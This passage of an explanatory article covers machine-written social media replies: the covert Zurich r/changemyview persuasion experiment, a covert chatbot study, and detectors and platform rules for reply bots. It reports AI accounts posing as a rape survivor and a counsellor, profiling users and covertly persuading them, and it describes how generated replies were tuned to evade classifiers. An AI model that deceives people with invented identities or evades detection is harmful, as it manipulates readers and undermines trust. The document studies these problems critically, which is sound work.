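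General suspicion is also harmful, because readers who ignore all replies ignore the genuine majority too. Schroeder and colleagues warn that people may start accusing each other of being bots, and that some operators may welcome exposure because it spreads distrust. Readers might then rely more on celebrities and verified accounts, leaving ordinary people with less influence.

Rival campaigns of equal size also distort what readers see, because they push every thread towards an even split. Suppose supporters and opponents of the road closure each add 15 fake replies to the original 30. The visible share of support rises from the true 40% (12 of 30) to 45% (27 of 60). With 100 fake replies on each side, it reaches almost 49% (112 of 230). This helps whichever side is really in the minority. To preserve the original 40%, opponents would have to add three replies for every two from supporters,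 and neither side has any reason to aim for that.

The two sides may not be equal. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that well-meaning swarms could balance malicious ones, since platforms tend to reward outrage and honest campaigners won't impersonate people. Researchers have begun to simulate such contests. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026), for example, describes a simulator in which rival agents send opposing messages to a network whose members' opinions are represented as numbers. These models can show how timing and budgets might matter, but simulated readers may not respond as the residents deciding about the road would.

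## What machine-written replies do to opinions and conversation

A resident who reads 15 fake replies supporting a road closure may conclude that most of the town wants it but still oppose it. Changing the resident's own opinion usually takes a convincing argument. Machine-written replies can also affect how much people write and whether they trust each other, even if nobody changes their mind.

### The experiment on r/changemyview

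On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they award its author a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly used language models to take part in these debates, according to their draft *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

The researchers' software picked posts that a model could answer without knowing about events after 2023. For each post it generated 16 candidate replies, and another model chose between them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content, so the accounts, though deceptive, were not fully automated. The software then posted the reply after a delay, typically about 15 minutes.

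| Condition | What the model had | Replies that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | the post | 17% | 12–23% |
| Personalised | the post and the author's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% | 13–25% |
| Community-aligned | extra training on earlier replies that had won deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | – | 3% | 2–3% |

A separate model guessed the author's details from their last 100 posts and comments so that the reply could be personalised. Personalisation made no detectable difference, since 17% and 18% are well within each other's margin of error.

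Many of the accounts also used invented identities. One posed as a male rape survivor, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments after the forum's moderators released them. In 42.9% of these, the account claimed a social, professional or personal identity, and 64.7% appealed to first-hand experience.

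### Why the persuasion rates are hard to interpret

The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they dropped every post that had since disappeared. If people who delete their posts are also less likely to award deltas, dropping those posts raises the success rate. The researchers don't say in the draft whether the human baseline also leaves out deleted posts.

The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or 7.7%. The draft's best condition was more than six times higher than the human rate, while this overall figure is a little under three times the human rate, which is still a large difference.

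The baseline is also weak. It includes every direct reply to a post, however hasty, while the model-written replies each ranked above 15 others and had a median length of 226 words. A comparison with good human replies would be more informative. *I understand your perspective* (2026) comes closer to this by using human comments that had already changed someone's mind. Crowdworkers overwhelmingly preferred the model-written alternatives, but people can prefer a reply without being persuaded by it.

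It is also unclear how much of the models' success came from lying. They could claim to be a rape survivor in one thread and a trauma counsellor in the next, which an honest commenter can't do. But Jaidka and Ahmed found that the models relied more on outside sources, and less on personal experience, than human commenters do. The experiment had no condition in which the models argued without inventing anything, so it can't separate the two explanations.

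People on r/changemyview have asked for counterarguments, and a delta shows only that they reported a change of view at the time. Nobody checked whether they still held the new view a week later. The experiment is good evidence that language models can win deltas, but much weaker evidence of how the models would affect the opinions of people who never asked for a debate.

### The dispute over consent

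The researchers contacted the moderators on March 17, 2025, after posting their last comments, and the moderators told the forum on April 26. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers apologised for breaking the rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so. They also said that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that they had reviewed every comment for harm. The university formally warned the principal investigator, but it considered the risks minimal and thought that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate.

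The moderators rejected this in a statement that the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces. They wrote that people don't visit the forum to be experimented on, and that OpenAI had already studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum, with no unwitting participants. They also objected that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments in their approved plan to personalised ones without going back to the ethics commission. The moderators feared that publication would encourage other researchers to do the same.

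The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. Its advice wasn't binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The prompt for the profiling model, which 404 Media also quotes, falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

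The researchers were right that nobody can measure undisclosed persuasion while disclosing it, and testing replies on archived posts can't show whether they would change the poster's mind. But this justifies only hiding the AI, not inventing a rape survivor persona or profiling strangers from their posting history. The profiling also didn't improve the results.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

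A much larger experiment, with participants who had agreed to take part, found a far smaller effect. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had registered voters from three American states use it for four weeks. They then randomly divided 3,160 of the voters into three groups.

For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's position on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever it could do so naturally in conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, one of these two also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their position.

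Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. The researchers also treated a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month as a hypothetical referendum. The open conversation moved the vote by 21 percentage points. The covert chatbot moved it by 1 point, with a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so its true effect could be zero.

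One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of its conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings.

The mentions also had little effect when they appeared. Among people who received the argument because of the experiment, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in an open one. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

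The comparison slightly favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured opinions right after it, while a covert mention could be weeks old when they measured its effect. Among people who'd had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099. This suggests that some of the effect fades, although these people weren't a random group. Even so, 0.099 is under a third of 0.36.

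### From private chats to public replies

A chatbot has few openings to discuss basic income because it has to wait until its user mentions money or work. A reply account can instead search for "basic income" and answer everyone who brings it up.

Passing remarks probably have a weak effect on opinions in reply sections too. A typical automated reply is one or two sentences long, which is closer to the covert chatbot's 54 words than to the open conversation's 212. The Zurich replies, at 226 words, were about as long as the open conversation and went to people who already wanted to discuss the subject. These differences may explain most of the apparent conflict between the two experiments.

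Users of the covert chatbot found it slightly more biased than the control group did and were slightly less inclined to keep using it or recommend it. This is a commercial risk for a company that depends on subscribers, but not for an operator whose account cost $8.

The effect is less clear when readers think a person is speaking. Chatbot users know they are talking to a machine, and these users had spent a month getting used to this one. Readers have less reason to trust a stranger who replies on social media, but the stranger can claim to have lived through the thing under discussion. Neither experiment tested which of these differences matters more.

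Most people who see a public reply are bystanders. Deltas show how a post's author reacted, and Velez and colleagues studied private conversations, so neither result covers people who read an exchange without joining in. Short replies probably change few bystanders' opinions directly, but the effect could add up across a large enough audience.

### More comments and lower ratings

Machine-written comments can still make a discussion busier, as they did on Weibo, which openly runs an AI commenter called CommentRobot. According to INFORMS, researchers examined over 106,000 posts by 64,000 users in January 2024, concentrating on each user's first encounter with the bot. Posts that received a bot comment got 23% more comments and 11% more likes, but their authors didn't become more active on Weibo afterwards.

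The bot tended to choose less active users, though active users gained more from its comments. Relevant comments with some social warmth worked best. Weibo's software chose which posts received comments, which could have made the comparison misleading, so the researchers added statistical corrections and a randomised experiment with 348 users. The result is believable for a bot that people recognise as a bot, but it may not hold for one that pretends to be an ordinary user.

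A higher comment count also doesn't measure the quality of the comments. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) tested this by putting 680 Americans into groups of five to discuss cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and basic income. Some groups had no AI, and the others each had one of four tools: a chat assistant, conversation starters, feedback on drafts, or suggested replies.

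All four tools made comments longer. With the chat assistant, the average length rose from 18.8 words to 28.6. But all four also led to more dislikes, and participants with the chat assistant or the conversation starters found the comments less informative and lower in quality. People rated the replies they received lower with every tool except suggested replies. Møller and colleagues conclude that AI also worsens the human conversation that follows it.

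Another possible explanation is that participants with a tool marked comments down because they suspected a machine had written them. They knew that such tools existed and believed that about 40% of the others were using AI, compared with 13.8% in the groups without a tool. In the chat groups, only 13–16% of comments directly reused the assistant's text, so people were mostly rating each other's writing.

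### Political comments after ChatGPT

In Møller and colleagues' study, 48.6% of the suggested replies that participants chose agreed with the other person and 21.4% disagreed. If this also happens in political forums, where people mostly answer their own side, AI could make threads friendlier and more one-sided.

In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) studied r/politics and report the pattern their title describes. They analysed 6.9 million posts and comments from the months around ChatGPT's release and the same months a year earlier. They scored each comment's politics from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by comparing its phrases with those that Democrats and Republicans used in Congress in 2021.

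After the release, comments by liberal authors moved further left and those by conservative authors further right, each by about 0.003. Most scores are close to zero, so this small shift was enough to move a median comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Comments also became slightly less toxic. Wang and colleagues attribute the polarisation to models' tendency to agree with whatever they are answering.

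The evidence for that explanation depends on a crude rule. The researchers used an old OpenAI detector to estimate the probability that a person wrote each comment, then labelled the 30% of comments with the lowest probabilities as machine-assisted. This rule would label 30% of comments whatever the true share was. The detector also gave the average comment only a 28.6% chance of being written by a person, although much of the sample predates ChatGPT.

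La Cava and colleagues, using a much stricter rule, found that machine text on r/politics peaked at 1.28% of long comments in 2023. Even if the true share were twice that, more than nine in ten of the comments that Wang and colleagues labelled machine-assisted would have been written by humans. The label may mostly identify people who write long, fluent, agreeable comments.

The before-and-after shift doesn't depend on the label, and it remained after several checks for the effects of elections and earlier trends. But if models had helped with 1% of comments, each of those would have had to be 0.3 more extreme to move the average by 0.003, and 0.3 is an enormous difference on this scale. Either many more people were using ChatGPT in its first three months than other evidence suggests, or something else caused much of the change. Wang and colleagues also stress that they measured what people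 posted, not what people believed.

### How well people recognise machine-written replies

Most readers can't reliably tell when a model wrote a comment. *LLMs Among Us* (Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner, 2024), an early test, had 36 students and 30 bots discuss world politics on a private copy of Mastodon, an open-source social network. The students correctly identified other accounts as human or bot only 42% of the time. The bots' personas affected the students' accuracy much more than the choice of model did.

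The test was harder than real life in one respect, because the students were also behaving artificially. They were playing assigned characters, using the same descriptions that the bots received.

In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed 203 people a real Reddit thread beside a generated one of the same length and structure, and asked which was human. Participants were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right more often when GPT-4o had written the fake thread (66%) than when Llama 3 had (56%).

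The best judges mostly noticed tone, formality and politeness. Several also thought the machine comments were longer, although the researchers had told the models to match the human word counts. The models were older and had no assigned personalities. Participants also knew that one thread in each pair was fake, a warning that people scrolling through replies don't get.

*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) had a similar result with news articles. Across 2,318 judgments, 1,054 people couldn't reliably distinguish human writing from that of six models, including small ones. Accuracy also fell as people got tired after about 30 judgments, and a popular post can easily have more replies than that.

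The Zurich draft claims that users never raised concerns about AI in its accounts' comments. This is limited evidence that nobody was suspicious, because the forum's Rule 3 seems to discourage such accusations and some users may have kept quiet. The moderators had to explain that discussing the fake accounts under their announcement wouldn't break the rule. Reddit had also removed several of the accounts for breaking its terms before the announcement.

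### When people are mistaken for bots

Poor judgment also leads readers to accuse real people. If a reader is right 61% of the time about both humans and bots, and 20 of 1,000 replies are automated, the reader will correctly suspect about 12 bots and wrongly suspect 382 people. Even in a thread where 29% of the replies are automated, about three in five of the reader's suspicions will be wrong.

This calculation is only illustrative, since people in real threads probably suspect far fewer than 39% of human replies. Even in Møller and colleagues' groups without AI tools, though, participants thought that 13.8% of the others were using AI. A few participants may have pasted in text from an outside chatbot, but most of these suspicions were probably mistaken.

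The cues people use to spot AI writing make some human writers more likely to be falsely accused. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes an autistic professor who was falsely accused of using AI to write emails, and an autistic student who thought her "formulaic" style had led to a similar accusation. These cases come from universities, but a formal, carefully worded reply on social media could easily raise the same suspicion. The baker who tidied up a message with a grammar tool might be accused before any of the bots. People whose jobs require politeness have the same problem, and *RealityTest* (2026) includes a Reddit discussion about call centre workers who are tired of callers mistaking them for AI.

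Being suspected of using AI hurts a writer even when the suspicion is wrong. Wu and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged a message and its sender more harshly if they believed that AI had helped to write it. In other experiments, people were less willing to share headlines labelled as AI-generated, even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. Yet readers in some studies preferred AI writing when they didn't know its source. The penalty seems to come largely from what readers believe about a text, so they can penalize an honest person whose stiff prose they mistake for AI writing and fail to penalize a bot they don't detect.

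People might respond by writing less, limiting who can reply to them or leaving, but there is little direct evidence of this. Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot made people less inclined to keep using it, but did not detectably reduce how many messages they sent during the experiment. Participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, so they had a good reason to stay.

The damage to r/changemyview is equally hard to measure. Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if members didn't trust that they were talking to people. One reader commented under Retraction Watch's article that they would stop being persuadable if AI debaters became common. That would be a serious loss for a forum where people go to have their minds changed, even if nobody left.

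## Detecting machine-written replies and the accounts behind them

A detector can measure how predictable a reply's wording is, or how closely it resembles known machine writing. It can also use the account's profile, its posting times and the accounts it interacts with. Wording is evidence of whether a model wrote the reply, but the account's behaviour is better evidence of whether a person controls the account.

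### Measuring how predictable the words are

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To test a reply, a detector runs it through a model and records the probability of each token given the ones before it. After "Thanks for", for example, "sharing" is much more likely than "walking". The detector averages the logarithms of these probabilities and flags the reply if the average is above a cut-off, because machine-written text tends to contain likely words more often than human writing does.

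Log-likelihood, the simplest of these tests, uses that average directly. Log-rank uses each word's position in the model's list of likely next words. Binoculars compares the results from two related models, which helps with texts that are surprising only because of their subject. None of these tests is trained on examples of machine writing, so in principle they also work on text from a model that nobody has studied.

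They work badly on short replies. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, trace the problem to the averaging. An average over ten words varies much more than an average over 200, just as ten coin tosses quite often give seven heads and 200 tosses almost never give 140. Some short human texts will therefore score very high by chance. If a cut-off wrongly flags a given share of human texts of length n₀, its false-positive rate at length n is:

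false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(z × √(n ÷ n₀))

Here z is the number of standard deviations between the human average and the cut-off at the original length, and Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. For a false-positive rate of 1%, z is 2.33. Halving the length raises the rate to 5.0%, and halving it again raises it to 12.2%.

The formula assumes that human texts get the same average score at every length. This held for Binoculars, where a cut-off meant to flag 5% of 200-token human texts flagged 29.4% of ten-token ones. With the log-likelihood test, short human texts scored lower on average, so the same procedure flagged only 1.0% of them but missed more machine text.

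A platform can avoid both errors by setting a separate cut-off for each text length. Janga and Zhan did this and kept the average false-positive rate near 5% at every length. With these cut-offs, Binoculars detected 59% of machine-written texts with 200 tokens but only 13% of those with 20, which is about the length of the rota-app reply to the baker. Janga and Zhan suggest that a detector should report that it has too little text when its detection rate would be this low. Their samples came from Wikipedia, news stories and Amazon reviews, so the exact rates may not apply to social media.

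### Training a classifier on examples

A classifier can use any difference between human and machine writing, including ones its developers never thought of. The developers collect texts whose origin they know, then train a small language model such as BERT to give high scores to the machine-written ones. They test it on texts they held back from training.

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) measured how realistic model-written replies are by testing whether a classifier could tell them from human ones. They had nine open models write one-sentence replies in the style of real users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. When the models were given only a description of each user, a BERT classifier distinguished their replies from human ones with at least 85% accuracy. Toxicity was one of the best clues on all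 three platforms, because the human replies were more toxic.

The researchers then tried to make the replies harder to detect. Describing the user's persona had made little difference, but showing the model ten of the user's own replies and adding relevant earlier posts both helped. So did generating 20 replies and keeping the one that a separate classifier was most likely to mistake for human writing. Detection accuracy fell to between 70% and 80%, and the imitations of X users were the hardest to detect.

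The replies that evaded detection were also less similar in meaning to what the users had written. This is a problem for researchers who want to simulate people, but less of one for an operator, because a bot selling a rota app doesn't need to say what a particular stranger would have said. The classifier was also trained and tested on output from the same models and prompts, an advantage that platforms lack.

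### Imitating 6,326 people

The choice of training examples therefore matters. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) point out that most earlier collections came from models that paraphrased existing texts or answered generic prompts. But the operator of a reply account wants a new message that fits a particular thread and a consistent character. The researchers set out to produce such messages, using real people as the characters.

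Researchers collected conversations from 20 Reddit forums and 16 Telegram chats, in 17 languages, and chose 6,326 people who had each taken part in at least 15 threads. For each person, they set aside the more recent half of the threads, up to 20, in which a model would imitate that person. One model read up to ten of the older threads and wrote a short persona, including the subjects the person liked and disliked. Software then found the five older threads most similar to the current one, to show how the person usually responded in similar discussions. Another model received all of this and wrote a reply at the point where the real person had replied, at about the same length.

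Two models of very different sizes did this both with and without the five similar threads, producing up to four imitations of each of 73,521 real messages. After discarding unusable pairs, the researchers had 263,594. They also replaced long dashes and curly quotation marks with plain ones unless the real person had used them, so that a classifier couldn't detect the imitations by punctuation alone.

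The best classifier trained on these pairs, built on the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa, had an AUC of 0.969 on messages from people who weren't in its training data. Its AUC was 0.990 for messages over 150 characters and 0.920 for those under 50. Binoculars had an AUC of only 0.615 on the same short messages. The classifier was slightly worse at detecting imitations written by the larger model and those written with the five similar threads. In Chinese, its AUC was only 0.733.

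### The fox8 test

All of those messages came from the researchers' own software, so Trokhymovych and colleagues also tested the classifiers on real bots from fox8, the Twitter botnet that accidentally posted ChatGPT's refusals in 2023.

Yang and Menczer noticed that some of the accounts posting those refusals kept linking to the same three websites. One was fox8.news, which is unrelated to the genuine news site fox8.com. They collected all 1,140 accounts that linked to any of the three and found that these accounts followed each other, mostly promoted cryptocurrency and used stolen selfies. For comparison, they added 1,140 human accounts from four older collections, with tweets written years before ChatGPT.

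The table gives each detector's AUC. For whole accounts, the researchers averaged the scores of each account's messages.

| Detector | Training examples | Researchers' own messages | fox8, single messages | fox8, whole accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | none | 0.665 | 0.550 | 0.688 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | none | 0.681 | 0.543 | 0.672 |
| OSM-Det | polished, summarised and generated texts | 0.603 | 0.620 | 0.861 |
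| MultiSocial classifier | mostly reworded social media posts | 0.700 | 0.582 | 0.744 |
| mBERT classifier | imitations of real users | 0.961 | 0.720 | 0.989 |
| XLM-RoBERTa classifier | imitations of real users | 0.969 | 0.714 | 0.972 |

The two classifiers trained on other data did much worse on fox8's messages than on text like their training data. OSM-Det's AUC fell from 0.999 to 0.620, and the MultiSocial classifier's fell from 0.974 to 0.582. Trokhymovych and colleagues conclude that reworded versions of existing posts aren't good enough training examples. A classifier trained on them probably learns to detect signs of rewording, which a bot's original reply may not have.

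Their own classifiers' scores also fell, from about 0.96 to about 0.72, so realistic imitation reduces the problem without solving it. Part of the drop may come from the labels, because Yang and Menczer couldn't guarantee that ChatGPT had written everything the fox8 accounts posted. If a detector correctly recognised a human-written message from one of those accounts, it would be counted as an error.

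In other ways, fox8 is an easy test. Its operator didn't use even a simple keyword filter to remove the refusals, and the text comes from early 2023, when models wrote less convincingly than they do now. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that a detector may do well on fox8 and still struggle with today's bots. The human tweets are also older than the bots' tweets and less often about cryptocurrency, so some of the 0.989 score may reflect differences unrelated to AI.

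### Why 20 messages are better than one

Averaging improves the results because chance errors partly cancel out. Suppose that the scores of human and machine messages both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that d is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Then:

AUC for one message = Φ(d ÷ √2)

AUC for n independent messages = Φ(d × √n ÷ √2)

An AUC of 0.72 means the average detector scores for human and machine-written messages are only 0.82 standard deviations apart, so the two distributions overlap heavily. Averaging the scores of 20 messages from each account leaves the distance between the averages unchanged but makes the spread about 4.5 times smaller. The AUC should therefore rise to about 0.995.

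With 20 messages per account, the mBERT classifier reached about 0.97. Ten independent messages would have been enough for that, so each message was worth about half an independent one. The likely reason is that messages from the same account resemble each other. Someone who writes stiffly will tend to score too high every time, and averaging can't remove an error that never changes. A correlation of only 0.05 between the scores of an account's messages would explain the whole gap. (The scores may also not follow a normal distribution.)

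For the same reason, each additional message adds less. Using all of each account's messages, up to 200 tweets, gave an AUC of 0.989, which is what about 15 independent messages would give.

People seem to benefit less from extra text. In the test by Bouleimen and colleagues, participants did best on Reddit threads with eight comments and close to chance on threads with 16, perhaps because they got tired. Only the improvement at eight was statistically clear.

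An account that replies every five minutes posts 20 messages in under two hours, so a platform loses little by waiting for that many. But an operator can spread 20 replies over 20 new accounts, which leaves the detector with one message from each. The detector can still average across those messages if something other than their wording shows that the accounts belong together.

### Profiles, timing and networks

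Botometer, a well-established tool for finding bots on Twitter, missed nearly all of the fox8 accounts, although it uses more than 1,000 features of an account, including its profile, posts and connections. Yang and Menczer note that its developers had trained it before ChatGPT appeared. The accounts also looked ordinary when viewed individually. Most were over seven years old, and they had an average of 74 followers and a plausible mix of posts, replies and retweets.

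The fox8 accounts stood out much more as a group than individually. Each followed about 13 others in the botnet, with little variation, whereas in real networks a few accounts have many followers and most have few. The chance of a reply between any two fox8 accounts was 0.2%, compared with 0.016% for other accounts that had posted the telltale phrase. A detector can look for such group patterns by comparing accounts' links, hashtags and posting times, without determining whether a model wrote the posts. This works only if the operator runs several accounts and lets them behave alike, and a method that detects one botnet may miss another.

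*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines an account's name, description and follower counts with scores for its tweets from Fast-DetectGPT and another text detector. It also writes the account's history as a string of letters, with O for an original post, R for a retweet and P for a reply, and compresses the string as one would a computer file. A repetitive string such as OPPOPPOPP compresses well, so high compression suggests automation.

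TRACE-Bot correctly classified 98.46% of accounts in fox8 and 97.50% in BotSim-24, a dataset that includes simulated bots. Profile data alone did just as well on fox8 and reached 99.00% on BotSim-24. Text scores alone gave 82% on fox8 and 80% on BotSim-24, and the order of posts alone gave 88% and 55%. Text scores and post order therefore added little to the profile data on these datasets.

TRACE-Bot's test was also easier than that of the classifiers of Trokhymovych and colleagues, which were not trained on fox8. TRACE-Bot was trained on 60% of the fox8 dataset and tested on other accounts from the same botnet. Many fox8 profiles mention cryptocurrency, so the system may only have learned to recognize this operator's profiles. An operator could evade that kind of detection by writing new profiles, without changing the replies.

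Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the right prompts can fool text detectors, and they use detector scores only as supporting evidence. Operators can also manipulate detectors built on language models. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) lists this weakness among the open problems in abuse detection.

User reports can add evidence that software misses. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people used a social network containing bots that had learned to avoid detection. Combining people's reports with AI detectors' predictions worked better than either alone.

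### When most flags are wrong

Even a good detector can flag more people than bots if bots are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a platform's 100,000 accounts are bots, and a detector catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of human accounts. It flags 900 bots and 990 people, so about 52% of its flags are wrong.

The table shows how the share of wrong flags changes if the detector still catches 90% of bots.

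| Share of accounts that are bots | False-positive rate 1% | False-positive rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 53% |
| 1% | 52% | 10% |
| 10% | 9% | 1% |

A detector's flags are therefore much more likely to be correct in a thread full of bots than across a whole platform. Running the detector only on accounts that have already drawn suspicion, for example by replying to strangers within seconds, raises the share of flags that are correct.

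Catching 90% of bots at a false-positive rate of 1% is also better than the best fox8 result implies. Under the normal model, a detector with an AUC of 0.989 catches about 82% of bots at that rate, and one with an AUC of 0.97 catches about 63%. For single messages, with an AUC of 0.72, the share caught is about 7%.

TRACE-Bot was 98.46% accurate in its fox8 test, where half the accounts were bots. The published precision and recall imply that it made seven mistakes in 456 accounts, including four people it classified as bots, a false-positive rate of about 1.8%. At the same error rates, on a platform with 1,000 bots among 100,000 accounts, it would flag about 990 bots and 1,740 people, so nearly two-thirds of its flags would be wrong.

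Yang and Menczer applied their average-score cut-off for OpenAI's 2023 detector to 1,986 random Twitter accounts, and it labelled 815 of them (41%) as bots. When they checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, only a few looked suspicious. Many of the others had posted only one or two very short tweets, so their average scores were based on very little text.

### People who write with help

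A text detector can correctly flag a reply as machine-written even when a person runs the account. The person may have drafted the reply with a chatbot, read it and posted it. A platform that treated AI writing as proof of automation would therefore remove real people's accounts.

People writing in a second language have a particular reason to use AI writing tools, but text detectors may flag their writing even if they don't use them. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a test of several detectors on essays for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The detectors misclassified more than half of these essays as AI-generated, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. The essays that every detector got wrong were unusually predictable, probably because their authors knew fewer English words and phrases.

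The same work found that detectors falsely flagged far fewer TOEFL essays after ChatGPT made their vocabulary sound more native, and more of the eighth-graders' essays after ChatGPT simplified theirs. A non-native speaker could therefore use ChatGPT to reduce the risk of being accused of using AI.

The detector company Turnitin later reported that it found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*. Nearly all social media replies are shorter than that, so the finding is less reassuring for social media than it may be for universities.

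Detectors also differ widely in how often they mistake human writing for machine writing. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. Binoculars flagged almost none of them, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25% and log-rank flagged all of them. On versions corrected by professional human editors, Fast-DetectGPT's false-positive rate rose from 25% to 32%, while that of MAGE, a trained classifier, fell from 17% to 8%.

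Park and colleagues used the detectors' standard settings, so a rate of 100% mostly shows that the cut-off was badly wrong for this kind of text. Without manuscripts by native speakers for comparison, they couldn't measure bias against non-native writers directly. But the authors and ideas were the same before and after editing, so the detectors must have been responding to style. Binoculars did well here but flagged 29% of ten-token human texts in Janga and Zhan's experiments, so this result alone doesn't make it a safe choice for replies.

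Pooling an account's messages can make false positives worse. If a person's ordinary style scores as high as a bot's, adding more of their messages increases the detector's confidence that they are a bot.

### Why researchers oppose automatic bans

Trokhymovych and colleagues released their detector publicly but say nobody should use it to ban accounts automatically. It can mistake real people for bots, so they want a human to review each case before a platform punishes anyone. Janga and Zhan also recommend against basing any decision about an individual on a short-text detector alone.

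A wrongly flagged person would find it hard to appeal because an AI detector gives only a label and a score. A plagiarism checker can show the accused the passage they supposedly copied, so they can compare the two texts. Someone who used a grammar tool only to tidy up their wording could say so, but would have no obvious way to prove it.

Human review helps only if the reviewer has better evidence than the detector. Suppose reviewers check the 1,890 flagged accounts from the earlier example, confirming 90% of the bots and wrongly confirming 10% of the people as bots. They would ban 810 bots and 99 people, so about 11% of the bans would be mistaken, compared with 52% without review. This assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the detector's. A reviewer who only reads the same stiff sentences will probably make many of the same mistakes.

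Reviewers need to look beyond the text to the account's behavior, such as whether it replied to 40 strangers in ten minutes or posted in sync with a group of other accounts. Experience with the subject may also help. Loth and colleagues found that people who reported more expertise judged news articles more accurately.

The main objection to reviewing every case is the time it would take. On a platform with 100 million accounts, the same detector would produce 1.89 million flags, and checking them at five minutes each would take about 157,000 hours. Kath and colleagues describe language models that summarise the evidence for reviewers, which could shorten the work. A platform could also wait for more messages before sending a case to a reviewer, or raise the detector's cut-off, but either change would leave more bots active.

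## What platforms forbid and how they enforce it

A platform can remove a reply without knowing whether a language model wrote it. Most of X's rules concern behaviour, such as replying to hundreds of strangers or hiding that software runs an account. LinkedIn focuses more on how generic the text is. Whether a platform judges behaviour or text affects which people it punishes by mistake.

| Platform | Measure against unwanted replies | What the platform has to judge |
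|---|---|---|
| X | Reply bots need a label, a named operator, an invitation and, if they use AI, prior approval | Whether software posted the reply, and whether the recipient asked for it |
| LinkedIn | Discourages generic AI content | The quality and originality of the text |
| Reddit | Deletes AI-generated posts and bans accounts that spam | The text and the account's behaviour |
| Threads (owned by Meta) | Authors can hold replies until they approve them | Nothing, because the author decides |

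Threads relies least on detection. According to Meta's *Threads Changelog*, outside apps have been able to create posts with reply approvals since February 2026. A bot can still reply to such a post, but nobody else sees the reply unless the poster approves it. This is practical for someone who gets four replies, but not 4,000.

### X's rules for reply bots

X's *Developer Guidelines* require an automated account to display an "Automated" label, name its operator in its biography and link to an account that a person manages. The bot may reply only to people who have engaged with it first, and only once per interaction. It must stop if someone tells it to.

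Under X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, a user invites a bot's reply by replying to its post or sending it a direct message, but not by following it. X specifically bans sending replies on the basis of a keyword search alone. The ban covers the fake MetaMask help desks as well as Stealth Mountain, a bot that only corrected misspellings of "sneak peek".

An AI reply bot also needs X's written approval before it starts. An unapproved bot breaks the rules even if its replies are helpful. Approval doesn't allow a bot to pose as a human. Neither document gives criteria for approval beyond following the other rules.

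These requirements don't apply to a person who drafts a reply with a chatbot and posts it by hand. X has no equivalent label for such text. Developers can mark a post as made with AI, but that setting is for AI-generated media, according to X's *Create or Edit Post*.

A person posting by hand still has to follow the general policy in X's *Authenticity* (2025), which bans bulk unsolicited replies, invented identities used to deceive, and promotion unrelated to the original post. The policy would apply roughly as follows to the replies to the baker who is closing on Mondays.

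| Reply | Position under X's rules |
|---|---|
| The second baker's own advice, tidied by a grammar tool | Allowed |
| A generated reply that a person picks and pastes in | Allowed, unless the person does this in bulk or uses a fake identity to deceive |
| A plug for the rota app, one of forty drafts its founder approved that morning | Probably banned as bulk unsolicited replies |
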